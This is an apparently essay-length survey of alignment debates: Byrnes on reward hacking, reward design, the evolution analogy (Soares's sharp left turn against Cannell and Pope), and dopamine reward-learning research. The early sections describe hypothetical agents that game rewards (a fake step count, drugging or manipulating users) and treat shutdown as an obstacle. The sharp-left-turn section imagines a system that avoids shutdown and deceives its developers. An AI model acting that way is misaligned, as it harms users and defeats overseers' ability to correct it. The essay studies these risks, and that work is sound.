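In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mainly from experience, but he thinks the “Era of Experience” plan would produce something like a human sociopath. His reply is largely about how an agent could cheat. To put numbers on one of his examples, suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for every 1,000 steps on the user's fitness tracker. If the user walks 8,000 steps in a day, the agent earns 8. If the agent attaches the tracker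 to a paint shaker that registers 50,000 steps, it earns 50.

If the user complains and the system moves the weight from steps to sleep, the agent could get more reward by drugging the user. Giving more weight to the user's feedback would not solve this, because the agent could force or manipulate the user into giving praise. Byrnes calls a system that can combine 100 such signals a "100-dimensional snake pit". A clever way of choosing between the combinations does not help if every one of them rewards something dangerous.

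Byrnes thinks developers can keep correcting rewards by trial and error for some time. But an agent good enough at planning would treat the off switch as an obstacle, and it might behave well until nobody could stop it.

A good reward function might not be enough either, because of goal misgeneralisation. Agents of this kind judge a plan by their learned values, and the reward corrects those values only after the agent carries out the plan. Similarly, people can refuse an addictive drug that their reward function would favour. Some alcoholics even take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. Most of us would admire this as self-control, but an artificial agent that did the same would in effect be editing the reward function its programmer wrote.

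Byrnes supports his claim about the snake pit with examples, which do not prove that every possible combination of signals is dangerous. But Silver and Sutton do not offer a reward function that avoids the problems in his examples, and their plan for correcting mistakes depends on the agent allowing the corrections. One commenter suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway before they can build extremely capable systems. Byrnes replied that companies could probably fix the dishonesty of the language models of the time with existing methods, but he was worried about later systems that rely much more on reinforcement learning.

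His reply also gives little support for copying the brain. He suggests that developers might copy whatever makes kindness rewarding to people, but admits that nobody knows how that part of the brain's reward function works.

### Taking people out of reward design

Mathewson, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks the bitter lesson applies to rewards too and that people should stop writing reward functions by hand. Sony's researchers had to revise their reward function repeatedly when they trained an agent for the racing game Gran Turismo. At first they rewarded progress around the track. If an opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it and collect the reward without risking a collision, so the researchers added a reward for overtaking. Even the simple reward in Go required someone to choose a precise rule for scoring the final position.

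Doing this much work for every new task would be impractical in the real world. Mathewson considers several alternatives. A program could infer a reward function from what experts do, or learn one from people's preferences. Agents could propose rewards for one another, or an outer loop could evolve the rewards.

Such a search might make the brain unnecessary as a model, since developers could find good rewards without knowing which ones evolution found. But Mathewson thinks evolving rewards might take a long time, and people would still have to judge whether the resulting behaviour was good. He expects rewards to keep coming from humans. Automated search has worked on tasks that a program can score, but to find a reward function that leads to compassion, it would need a way to score compassion that also works on agents that have learned to fake it.

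Another obstacle, Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), is that future reward functions will be written in code rather than natural language. A developer can simply ask a language model to be kind, but a reward function has to specify what counts as kind.

### Limits that machines do not share

Brains also evolved under limits that do not apply to computers. Neurons are slow compared with electronic circuits, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Genes have limited room for instructions. A parent cannot copy what it has learned into its young, so every animal has to start again.

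Marblestone's staged training signals would suit humans, because they are compact and help a child learn from a single childhood. Developers can give a machine far more practice and copy what it has learned as often as they like, so a signal that saves experience is worth less. DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that human mathematicians had created over many years. It then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

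Some inborn traits may also exist because animals have to survive while they learn. Silver and colleagues give the example of a newborn gazelle, which may need to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. A robot can instead learn in a simulator, where a fatal mistake does not destroy it. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris told Quanta Magazine that AI researchers are "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology.

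Learning from little data still matters where experience is slow or expensive. Silver and Sutton themselves point out that a new drug needs real-world trials, which take time. Energy use is another reason to study the brain. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who heads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, says no artificial network could run on the brain's 20 watts. But a fair comparison is difficult because researchers disagree about whether hundreds of millions of years of evolution count as part of the brain's training. Imitating biology in too much detail also uses a lot of computing power.

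None of this does much to weaken Byrnes's argument from safety. He is interested in the circuits behind compassion because of what they make people want. A machine that is faster than a brain and easier to copy would need good motives at least as much as a person does.

### How much there is to copy

Neuroscientists don't understand the brain's learning and reward systems well enough for an engineer to rebuild them. They can train artificial networks to match recordings from the brain, but they may then have two systems they don't understand. In *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)* (2025), Arbib warns that success in fitting the data must not distract researchers from finding out how the brain works. The AI researcher Zhi-Hua Zhou says in *Inspired, but not mimicking* (2022) that turning findings about the brain into effective algorithms is often very difficult, and that "the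 return is often marginal".

The older borrowings show that a partial or even mistaken account of the brain can be useful. Ramaswamy's group reported a more recent example in preliminary work from 2024, in which artificial networks learned better when their neurons fired at different rates. But an improvement in learning is easy to measure, and engineers who copied human sympathy from a rough account would find it much harder to tell whether they had got it right.

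Many researchers want to borrow ideas from the brain without copying it. Zhou thinks neuroscience can suggest what to try, while mathematics and engineering usually have to supply the method. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and colleagues argued in 2017 that many of the ideas behind leading AI algorithms came from psychology and neuroscience, as *The Neuroscience of Spatial Navigation and the Relationship to Artificial Intelligence* (2020) notes.

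In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador and colleagues (2023) call for more investment in NeuroAI, research that joins neuroscience and AI. They also propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to deal with the physical world as skilfully as the living one. They want researchers to concentrate on abilities that all animals share, after more than 500 million years of evolution, instead of language and games. A machine could pass this test with circuits quite unlike an animal's. But the test measures only skill, so an artificial rat that forages as well as a real one might still have motives that would be dangerous in a more powerful machine.

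Understanding the brain better could also make AI more dangerous. Someone who discovered how the cortex learns so quickly might build a much more capable agent without knowing what makes people kind. Byrnes thinks companies can build powerful and profitable agents without a safe reward function, so it matters which discovery comes first. He thinks neuroscientists are pursuing the two in the wrong order by focusing on the learning subsystem. The brain maps that Marblestone wants could speed up work on both. But this worry is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the bitter lesson. If engineers with enough computing power have little to learn from the brain, publishing its algorithms should not add much danger.

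## Did evolution fail or succeed at giving humans the goals it selected for?

Evolution is the only process known to have produced minds as capable as ours without a designer, so people who think about AI often ask how well human goals match what selection favoured. Some see humans as a warning, because selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, yet humans invented contraception. Others see a great success because there are so many of us.

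### The warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have pressed the warning hardest. It has four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured inclusive fitness in our ancestors.
2. The people who resulted do not want inclusive fitness as such. They want things like food, sex, friendship and children.
3. Wanting those things served fitness well while people could do little to change their surroundings. The gap widened as their abilities grew.
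4. So training a system for some objective X need not yield a mind that wants X, and the difference may stay hidden until the mind becomes very capable.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues supplied the usual vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). A base optimiser is a process that searches for systems that do well on some objective. In AI this is usually gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. Sometimes the system it finds is also an optimiser, with its own objective, and is called a mesa-optimiser. In their biological example, evolution is the base optimiser, and its objective is roughly inclusive fitness. Unlike a plant, a brain can pursue goals, and those goals may not match fitness.

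Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) describes how human goals diverged from fitness. An ape eats because it is hungry and has sex because it feels good. It can't do either for the sake of fitness because it can't follow the reasoning. People came to understand that reasoning, but they didn't start eating and having sex for the sake of fitness. They invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of good food with calculations of its effect on fitness.

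Soares expects something similar in AI and calls it a "sharp left turn". He thinks a system's abilities will at some point extend far beyond its training, but its good behaviour won't extend as far. He imagines a team that trains a system in video games to let certain characters remove it from play. The system complies, and the team concludes that it will also accept shutdown in the real world. Later, when the system understands the world much better, it starts to avoid shutdown and deceive the team.

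Abilities carry over to new situations when goals do not, Soares argues, because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, while nothing comparable pulls a system towards the goals its makers intended. Yudkowsky gave a similar answer in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which Byrnes quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). An engineer who is wrong about steel finds out when the bridge falls down, but reality doesn't "hit back" at a goal that fits the training objective in every case so far and departs from it elsewhere.

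Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument again in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the chapter challenges the intuition that if we keep selecting friendly AIs, we will end up with friendly AIs. Soares retold the chapter's example on the Clearer Thinking podcast. Humans evolved a taste for sugar and fat long before Oreos and Doritos existed, and new technology turned a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them into a big one.

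One objection is that many people want children. In *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. Sperm banks have to pay donors, while people compete hard for promotions and places at elite universities. Most tyrants did not try to use their power to have thousands of children.

Even devoted parents may not care about their genes. Suppose a treatment replaced all the DNA in a child's cells with different molecular machinery, left her personality unchanged and made her immune to every illness. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many parents would be thrilled, even though the genes they had passed on would be gone. They fear that an AI might care about friendliness the way people care about fitness. Such an AI would eventually invent something that satisfied its version of friendliness but was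 worthless to us.

### The case for success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell objects that Soares criticises a detail of how human motivation works and ignores the outcome. Cannell measures evolution's success roughly by the number of copies of human genes, and he puts humans above 10,000 on a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1.

He also argues that if intelligence tended to stop brains from promoting reproduction, we might expect to find traces of species that became intelligent and then died out because they stopped having young. No one has found, for example, the ruins of a city built by dinosaurs or by the ancestors of elephants.

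Cannell also rejects the claim that people don't want fitness. Noble families cared a lot about bloodlines. In Cannell's view, an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin was explicitly pursuing fitness, even though biologists had not yet defined it. Such people also provide a safeguard, because if everyone else's motives stopped leading to children, the genes of those who wanted descendants would become more common.

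In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), Katja Grace describes selection more broadly, as favouring whatever tends to exist, including genes, memorable ideas and rocks at the bottom of mountains. By that standard, people may be doing astonishingly well. They have a decent chance of lasting a very long time, and perhaps of reaching other galaxies, despite having urges suited to life 200,000 years ago. Grace also thinks there is a large chance that they will ruin these prospects.

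Kaj Sotala questions the first step of the warning. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), he argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not a fixed goal. Thick fur may raise an animal's fitness in an ice age and lower it when the climate warms, because fur takes energy to grow. In contrast, developers who train a program to classify pictures always select for classifying them the way the developers want. So if the analogy with evolution holds at all, Sotala argues, AIs should be much more likely than people to do what they were selected for.

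A defender of the warning could reply that selection always favoured leaving more copies of genes, and only the means changed. A Go program also has to change its tactics as its opponents improve, while still aiming to win. But the program can represent a winning position from early in its training, whereas our ancestors had no concept of fitness that selection could act on. Sotala's objection therefore weakens any claim that AI will miss its target by as much as people did, but it doesn't show that a steady target is enough to make a system want it.

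Evidence from other animals is also somewhat encouraging. Selection is mindless and changes genes far more slowly than brains learn, yet most animals alive today learn to find food, avoid predators and mate with their own species, as animals have for hundreds of millions of years. However, this evidence comes only from survivors. Animals whose rewards drew them towards predators left no descendants. Evolution could continue despite enormous numbers of these failures, but the developers of a dangerous AI might not recover from even one.

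### Large numbers and relative success

Several commenters told Cannell that he was using the wrong measure of success. Within a population, selection favours genes that become more common relative to alternative versions, whether or not the population grows.

One of them described a gene that helps its carriers slightly and harms everyone. To put numbers on it, suppose that each animal has one parent and inherits the parent's version of the gene. When the gene is very rare, animals without it leave 1.2 young each and carriers leave 1.3. As the gene spreads, everyone's number falls:

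| Share of animals with the gene | Young per animal without it | Young per carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Almost 100% | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Carriers always do better than the others, so the gene spreads until nearly every animal has it. By then the population is shrinking by a tenth each generation. A gene with the opposite effects would help the whole population but disappear, because its carriers would do worse than the others.

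A commenter on Grace's essay raised the same objection, pointing out that the Price equation, which describes how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next, has no term that rewards total existence.

Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups and species, and that organisms have evolved defences against genes that spread at their expense. His critic replies that selection within populations has nearly all the effect. Measured by how well they spread their genes within a population, people fall far short of what they could achieve, since a man who wanted to spread his genes could spend his life donating to sperm banks. The critics describe selection more accurately, but Cannell only needs to show that humans are not a catastrophic failure, and so far it would be hard to call them one by either measure.

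Another commenter on Grace's essay raised a stronger objection to the optimistic reading, observing that surviving and spreading through the galaxy are useful for almost any goal, so it is not surprising that people want to do them. An AI would probably have the same reasons to survive, whatever it wanted. Human survival is therefore poor evidence that an AI would adopt a goal, such as looking after people, that did not help with its other plans.

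### Which loop is the training run?

These arguments all assume that something in human history corresponds to training an AI. It could be evolution or the learning each person does in a lifetime.

| In AI development | If evolution is the training run | If a lifetime is the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Training procedure | Natural selection | Learning from experience |
| What training rewards | Inclusive fitness | Sweetness, relief from pain and other innate rewards |
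| What training changes | Genes | Connections in the brain |
| Trained system | A person, who goes on learning | An adult, who also goes on learning |
| Developers and their code | No clear counterpart | Evolution and the genome |

Eating too much ice cream illustrates a different failure depending on whether evolution or a lifetime is treated as the training run. If evolution is the training run, selection trained humans to like sweetness when the sweetest foods were things like fruit and honey, and that training failed to carry over to ice cream. If a lifetime is the training run, a child tastes ice cream, gets a reward and learns to want more of it. Her training has worked exactly as its reward function specified, and the fault lies in the reward function, which was suited to a world without ice cream.

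The predictions for AI also differ. If evolution is the right comparison, training will tend to produce goals that nobody chose but that correlated with success. Perfecting the reward function may not help, since evolution already selected for fitness itself. If learning within a lifetime is the right comparison, we should compare what adults want with their innate rewards. These match much more closely than human goals match fitness, since people generally do want good food, sex and company. The choice of reward function would then matter a great deal, and a good one would have a reasonable chance of producing good motives.

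Reward would still not determine those motives exactly. Reward trains a learner by changing what it is likely to do in future, but that doesn't mean the learner will want reward, as Byrnes's example of refusing an addictive drug showed. The AI researcher Alex Turner puts this as "Reward is not the optimization target". So comparing AI training with a lifetime doesn't imply that every AI will try to seize control of its own reward signal, or guarantee that an AI will want what its reward measures.

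Quintin Pope makes the strongest case for the lifetime comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argues that each child's brain learns afresh from its own surroundings, so ancient and modern people are separate training runs rather than the same system during training and after release. The differences between them, he concludes, tell us little about how a trained system will behave in new situations. Elsewhere he argues that human learning within a lifetime is a much better guide than evolution to how AIs will acquire values.

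A woman who grew up before the contraceptive pill and started taking it as an adult is closer to a trained system in a new environment. But she could still want sex, love and, at some point, children, while the pill removed most of the risk of pregnancy. This fits the view that her motives came from innate rewards and carried over well. It also shows that motives can stay the same while their effect on fitness changes greatly.

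### Why human abilities took off

Pope separately attributes the sudden growth in human abilities to culture, which let people pass on what they learned, as most animals cannot. He assumes that a brain makes at least two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one in that time. Once human culture passed on even a ten-thousandth of what people learned, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times faster than through genes.

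Pope thinks AI developers have no comparable reserve to release. They already put most of their computing power into a single large training run, whereas an imitation of evolution would divide it among millions of small learners and delete each one. He thinks AI progress could still become very fast if AIs helped with AI research or gathered their own training data. But he expects that developers will be able to experiment with those processes as they go, and that existing safety methods will keep working with ordinary fixes.

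To repeat evolution's failure, a developer would have to build a learner whose rewards did not refer to human values, devote billions of times more optimisation to it than to the outer loop, and leave it unsupervised. Pope compares this to a car company run by insane space clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing from the fact that its cars explode.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because we often understand why something happened in the past and the mechanism rarely applies directly to AI. Pope replies that the two situations look similar on the surface but have completely different causes.

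Pope's point weakens the case for a sudden leap in ability more than it weakens the warning about goals. If culture explains the human leap, we can't assume that AI will make a similar one. But the fourth step of the warning doesn't depend on culture. It requires only a training process that judges a system's behaviour without checking its goals, and gradient descent can be such a process. It still helps Pope's case that gradient descent directly changes the network that will hold the goals, whereas selection can influence a person's goals only through genes, before that person has learned anything.

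### A designer who went away

Byrnes agrees with Pope that a human lifetime is a better match for a training run than evolution is. In his comparison, the genome is like the code that trains a program to play Pac-Man, and an adult is like the trained program. Evolution is then at most an automated search over a few settings in the code. Byrnes is not reassured by this, and he uses a story about a demigod called Ev to explain why.

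In a thought experiment, Ev, a designer who stands for evolution, creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm, a reward for sugar, a penalty for injury and many other sensible drives. She tests them in Africa at that time, adjusts a few settings and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are taking Ozempic to suppress the hunger she designed. They satisfy their drive to explore by playing video games indoors, and some care intensely about the position of Jupiter.

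Ev wrote both the reward function and the learning algorithm, but she was still surprised because the world had changed since her tests, mainly through people's own actions. Byrnes expects capable AIs to keep learning and inventing as people do, and so to keep creating situations their designers never tested. He also thinks human culture tends to drift over time towards triggering innate drives more strongly and directly, though many individuals resist.

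Unlike Ev, who left people alone for 100,000 years, developers can test a system, inspect its workings and supervise it closely. Byrnes considers this advantage important, but he doubts that tests before release can give much confidence about a system that will keep learning for years. He finds it just as hard to predict what humanity will be like, even though he has seen a great deal of human behaviour.

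Pope and Beren Millidge are more hopeful, partly because knowing what you want is generally easier than knowing how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* summarises their view as being that an AI could similarly learn what people want in situations well beyond its own abilities. Byrnes replies that this works if the AI is robustly motivated to do what people want, but that nobody has shown that such a motive would survive as the AI acquired new ideas and options.

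### What one species can prove

Soares calls human evolution "the one real example of intelligence being developed". One example can prove that something is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens.

A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* separated claims that others were conflating. Nearly everyone accepts that a system trained on X might or might not end up wanting X. They disagree about how likely it is to fail catastrophically at X if its developers take no special care. The commenter guessed about 50% for the kind of AI they expected, and thought Soares would say perhaps 90%. They thought human evolution was too unlike AI training to help settle the number.

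The absence of dinosaur cities is also weak evidence. It could mean that intelligent species rarely stop reproducing, or just that they are rare. Cannell also acknowledges a selection effect, since nobody would be here to discuss the question if our own ancestors had died out in this way.

Cannell says that people haven't given up DNA and that predicting they might is not evidence of failure. He is right about the prediction, but the thought experiment about the child is also about what parents want now. Researchers could study this by asking parents whether they would accept the treatment, even though it doesn't exist yet.

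It is less clear whether a world of healthy people without DNA would be a failure by evolution's standard. Every gene that selection favoured in our ancestors was made of DNA, so our history fits equally well with an objective of making copies of DNA, of any molecule that did the same job, or in accurate computer simulations. Commenters on both Cannell's and Grace's essays pointed out that a future without DNA would be a failure under some of these objectives and a success under others, and that nothing in the past shows which objective is correct.

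In AI this ambiguity is more than verbal because, unlike natural selection, developers usually have intentions. If an AI's training fits several objectives and the AI adopts one that its developers would hate, it has failed by the standard of what they intended.

### Wanting X and producing X

Cannell and Soares disagree in large part because they use different tests. Cannell asks whether human brains produced a lot of fitness, and Soares asks whether people want it. Hubinger and colleagues have terms for both. A system's mesa-objective is the objective it uses to choose what to do. Its behavioural objective is the one a perfect observer would infer from its behaviour. Someone watching our ancestors might have inferred that they were pursuing fitness, although hunger, fear and love guided their choices.

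If a system can transform its surroundings, we need to know what it wants, as well as what results it has produced, to predict what it will do with new options. Results alone might be enough if conditions never changed. The commenter who separated the claims thought Cannell was also assuming that a system that wants something closely related to X will produce a lot of X. This may be true of a Sumerian who wants his family to prosper, but the commenter thought the assumption would fail spectacularly in many other cases, especially for an AI that could invent new technology and reshape the world.

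Cannell's test is also easy to pass. He gives extinction a score of 0 and treats anything well above that as success. Another commenter on his essay proposed measuring a species' success by its total body mass, and noted that cattle do better than humans by that measure because we breed them for food. Few people would be satisfied with an AI that made them successful in that sense.

His measure also applies to a whole species. He calls it ridiculous to expect every individual to pursue fitness, and with billions of people it doesn't matter much that some have no interest in children. A world with many AIs of roughly equal power might have a similar margin for error. But if one system became much more powerful than all the others, its goals would matter a great deal, and it wouldn't help that AIs had the right goals on average.

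### Observations that would favour each side

Soares would not be reassured by an AI that answers moral questions well, since it could know what people value without sharing those values. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and seeing AIs pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn might too, though he can't specify the thresholds in advance. He admits this is inconvenient, because people who doubt him now may keep doubting until it is too late.

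Pope's forecast is easier to check. He expects safety methods designed for weaker systems to keep working, with some repairs, as abilities grow. If a system still behaves well after a large gain in ability, that is evidence for his view, particularly if the system works unsupervised for long periods and has real opportunities to misbehave. Soares's view would gain support if a system that had behaved well in training clearly understood what its developers wanted but began to pursue something else after such a gain.

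An experiment could also test how much Pope's distinction between separate training runs matters. Researchers could train a system in one environment and move two copies to a new one, where the first stops learning and the second keeps learning under the same reward. They could train a third system in the new environment from the start. If only the first copy pursued the wrong goal, continued training would be a good remedy. If the second copy also kept its old goal, or used what it learned to pursue that goal more effectively, the warning would look much stronger.

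Yudkowsky and Soares would have to revise their account of what humans want if men began bidding their life savings for the chance to donate sperm, or if most parents refused the DNA treatment because they wanted their own genes to continue. Cannell would have to revise his if archaeologists found that an intelligent species had died out because it lost interest in having young, or if humans began to disappear for the same reason.

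## Does the brain learn from reward as artificial systems do?

Byrnes and Marblestone want to give machines some of the brain's innate rewards. This can work as they hope only if a machine learns from those rewards much as a brain does. Most of the evidence on how brains learn from reward concerns dopamine neurons. These cells are clustered in the midbrain and release the chemical dopamine in many other regions, including the striatum, which helps select actions.

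### Dopamine and prediction error

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared recordings from dopamine neurons in awake monkeys with temporal-difference learning. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell well below its usual rate when the juice was due.

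The errors of a temporal-difference learner follow the same pattern, as in the earlier example of the light and the juice.

The fall in firing came more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to mark the time, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of when to expect the juice. Schultz and colleagues modeled the light as a series of signals, one for each moment after it came on, each with its own weight. The model's errors matched the recordings well, but the researchers acknowledged that virtually nothing was known about how the brain represents a stimulus over such a delay.

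The neurons responded to a morsel of apple as they did to juice, and each response appeared in 55 to 80% of the neurons. This suggested that they all sent roughly the same number. The model takes a measure of reward as an input, so it explains how a monkey could learn from juice but not why juice is rewarding.

These recordings could not show that the bursts cause learning. *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether they do, using a procedure called blocking. A rat first learns that a sound predicts sugar water, and then a light comes on together with the sound. The rat learns little about the light because it already expects the sugar, so the prediction error is 0. If dopamine carries the error, activating dopamine neurons as the sugar arrives should make the rat learn about the light.

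The researchers used genetically modified rats whose dopamine neurons they could activate with laser pulses through an optical fibre. When they later turned on the light by itself, rats that had received the pulses along with the sugar spent more time at the sugar port than two control groups, one without the modification and one that had received the pulses between trials. The difference was clear on the first test trial, but averaged over all three trials it fell just short of statistical significance.

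To test whether the pulses had simply made the sugar more enjoyable, the researchers paired them with one of two flavours of sugar water that rats liked equally. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour.

In another experiment, the rats got plain water instead of sugar. The control rats soon lost interest, but rats that got pulses with the water kept going to the port. The next day, without pulses, these rats still reached the port sooner than the controls but spent no more time there.

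A burst of dopamine activity can therefore cause learning. It is harder to say whether natural bursts do the same, because artificial stimulation can be stronger than any natural burst. For example, some experimenters made animals move by stimulating dopamine neurons. When others matched the stimulation to natural levels, it no longer triggered movement but still drove learning.

### Many predictions at once

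A standard temporal-difference learner predicts only the average reward. If a cue is equally likely to lead to 0 or 10 drops of juice, the learner's prediction settles around 5, although it never gets 5 drops. In distributional reinforcement learning, a more recent method from AI, the learner makes many predictions that together describe the range of possible rewards.

It can do this by giving positive and negative errors different weights. Suppose an optimistic predictor counts positive errors three times as heavily as negative ones. Its prediction settles at 7.5, where the weighted errors balance because 3 × (10 − 7.5) equals 7.5 − 0. A pessimistic predictor with the opposite weights settles at 2.5. If 5 drops then arrive, the optimistic predictor has a negative error and the pessimistic one has a positive error.

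In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) looked for this pattern in recordings of dopamine neurons in mice. The mice received one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. When they got 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly more than usual and 10 fired significantly less. In the mouse with the most recorded cells, 6 of 16 fired more and 5 fired less, so differences between animals cannot fully explain the result.

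In a second task, each smell signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward to the mice. Some neurons responded to the 50% smell almost as strongly as to the 90% smell, and others responded almost as weakly as to the 10% smell. Of 31 neurons, 10 were significantly optimistic and 9 were significantly pessimistic, whereas under the standard theory about 3 in total would reach significance by chance.

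The neurons that gave more weight to positive errors also tended to need a larger reward before they fired more than usual, as the theory predicts. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020) report in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* that the team could reconstruct the range of rewards in the task from the neurons' firing alone. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* describes a similar mixture of predictions in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates, so the pattern is not limited to mice or to dopamine neurons.

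In this case, AI researchers invented the method first and then found signs of it in the brain. Dabney and colleagues note that the method can improve the performance of deep learning systems by a factor of two or more. The signs of it in the brain are good evidence that brains and machines can arrive at similar solutions, but they don't support Marblestone's case for borrowing from the brain, since engineers already had the method.

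### Rewards now and rewards later

Standard learners also use a single discount for delay, which mixes up a reward's size with its timing. With a discount of 0.9 a second, a reward of 1 that is one second away and a reward of 1.52 that is five seconds away are both worth about 0.9, so the learner can't distinguish them. If it also makes a prediction with a discount of 0.5, the two rewards are worth 0.5 and about 0.05. The learner can then calculate each reward's size and timing by comparing its predictions.

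Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, trained eight mice to associate four smells with water that arrived after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. Some dopamine neurons responded strongly only to the smell for the shortest delay, while others responded gradually less as the delay grew. The estimated discounts averaged 0.56 a second across 50 neurons and varied widely. The researchers could read the expected delay from the neurons' combined responses.

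They also recorded neurons while mice watched a virtual corridor move past on the way to a reward. Some neurons fired faster and faster as the reward approached, while others slowed down. A range of discounts across neurons could explain both patterns. Among the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks on the same day, a neuron's discount in one task was moderately correlated with its discount in the other (r = 0.45). This suggests that the discount is partly a fixed property of the cell.

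The finding might also explain why people and animals tend to discount steeply over short delays and more gently over longer ones. No single fixed discount can produce this pattern, but a mixture can. If one neuron has a discount of 0.9 per second and another has 0.3, the average value of a reward falls by 40% over the first second of delay, 25% over the next and 16% over the third. But the discounts of the recorded neurons did not correlate with discounting in the mice's behaviour, measured by how fast they licked while waiting for water, so it is unclear how much the behaviour depended on these neurons' discounts.

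Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, combined the two ideas. The dopamine neurons they recorded differed both in how steeply they discounted future rewards and in their sensitivity to reward size. The researchers could estimate how much reward a mouse expected, and when, from the first 450 milliseconds of the neurons' response to a cue. In this study, the predicted timing did correlate with the mice's behavior while they waited.

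Part of this variety depends on where in the brain the dopamine goes. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* compared three parts of the rat striatum. Prediction errors reflected rewards over the longest periods in the lower part and the shortest in the upper outer part. An animal may need this range because singing depends on feedback within a second, while hunting can take hours.

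### Rival accounts of dopamine

All of these results extend the prediction-error theory, but some neuroscientists think the theory is wrong or seriously incomplete. In the standard theory, an animal that sees a light predicts what will follow. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that animals instead learn backwards from a reward, by working out what came before it more often than chance would explain. They found that dopamine release fitted this kind of learning better than it did prediction errors.

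The two theories disagree about what should happen when an animal also gets rewards without a cue. Suppose a tone comes on 20 times a day and a food pellet always follows. The experimenter then adds 20 pellets a day that come without a tone. The tone still predicts a pellet every time, but it now comes before only half of the pellets, so it is a weaker candidate for their cause. If dopamine reflects causes, the dopamine burst at the tone should shrink.

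The standard theory could also account for a smaller burst, because the prediction error at the tone depends on how much better things look than they did a moment earlier, and free pellets make the waiting period better. Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*. They trained rats on two cues, each with its own kind of reward, and then gave only one kind for free. A better waiting period should reduce the response to both cues. Instead, dopamine responses fell for the cue whose reward had become free, and a model that learns causes fitted the results better than a standard reinforcement-learning model did.

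This counts against a learner that adds all rewards into one value, but less clearly against one that predicts each kind of reward separately, because free food of one kind would then change only the predictions for that kind.

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, question whether the dopamine signal is an error at all. They tracked the face and body movements of untrained mice as the mice learned that a cue predicted a reward after a pause. Differences in the mice's first dopamine responses to the reward were related to how their behaviour developed, but not to how they learned the cue's value. When the researchers raised dopamine activity by amounts that matched natural levels, several of the effects did not fit value learning but did fit a model in which dopamine sets how fast the mouse's policy changes.

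An error sets both the direction and the size of a change to an estimate, whereas a learning rate sets only the size, so something else in the brain would have to supply the direction. The mouse could then improve its policy directly, without first learning how good each situation is.

In *Mesolimbic dopamine encodes reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*, Mah, Golden and Constantinople tested a related idea in rats. Animals learn faster when their surroundings change often. If dopamine release reflected the prediction error multiplied by the learning rate, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.3 would triple the release for the same error. Mah and colleagues conclude that dopamine reflects the error alone, but their preprint concerns rats updating reward estimates in a familiar task, whereas Coddington and colleagues studied mice learning what to do for the first time.

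Researchers also disagree about what animals learn from dopamine signals. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons during learning. The rats learned which event followed each cue, even when that event was not a reward, but the cues before the activation did not become valuable in themselves.

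This offers another way to read the blocking experiment by Steinberg and colleagues. Their rats may have learned that the light signals sugar, rather than that the light is good. If the sugar later made them ill, rats that had learned this could lose interest in the light at once. Rats that had only stored a value for the light would first have to respond to it again and find the outcome worse.

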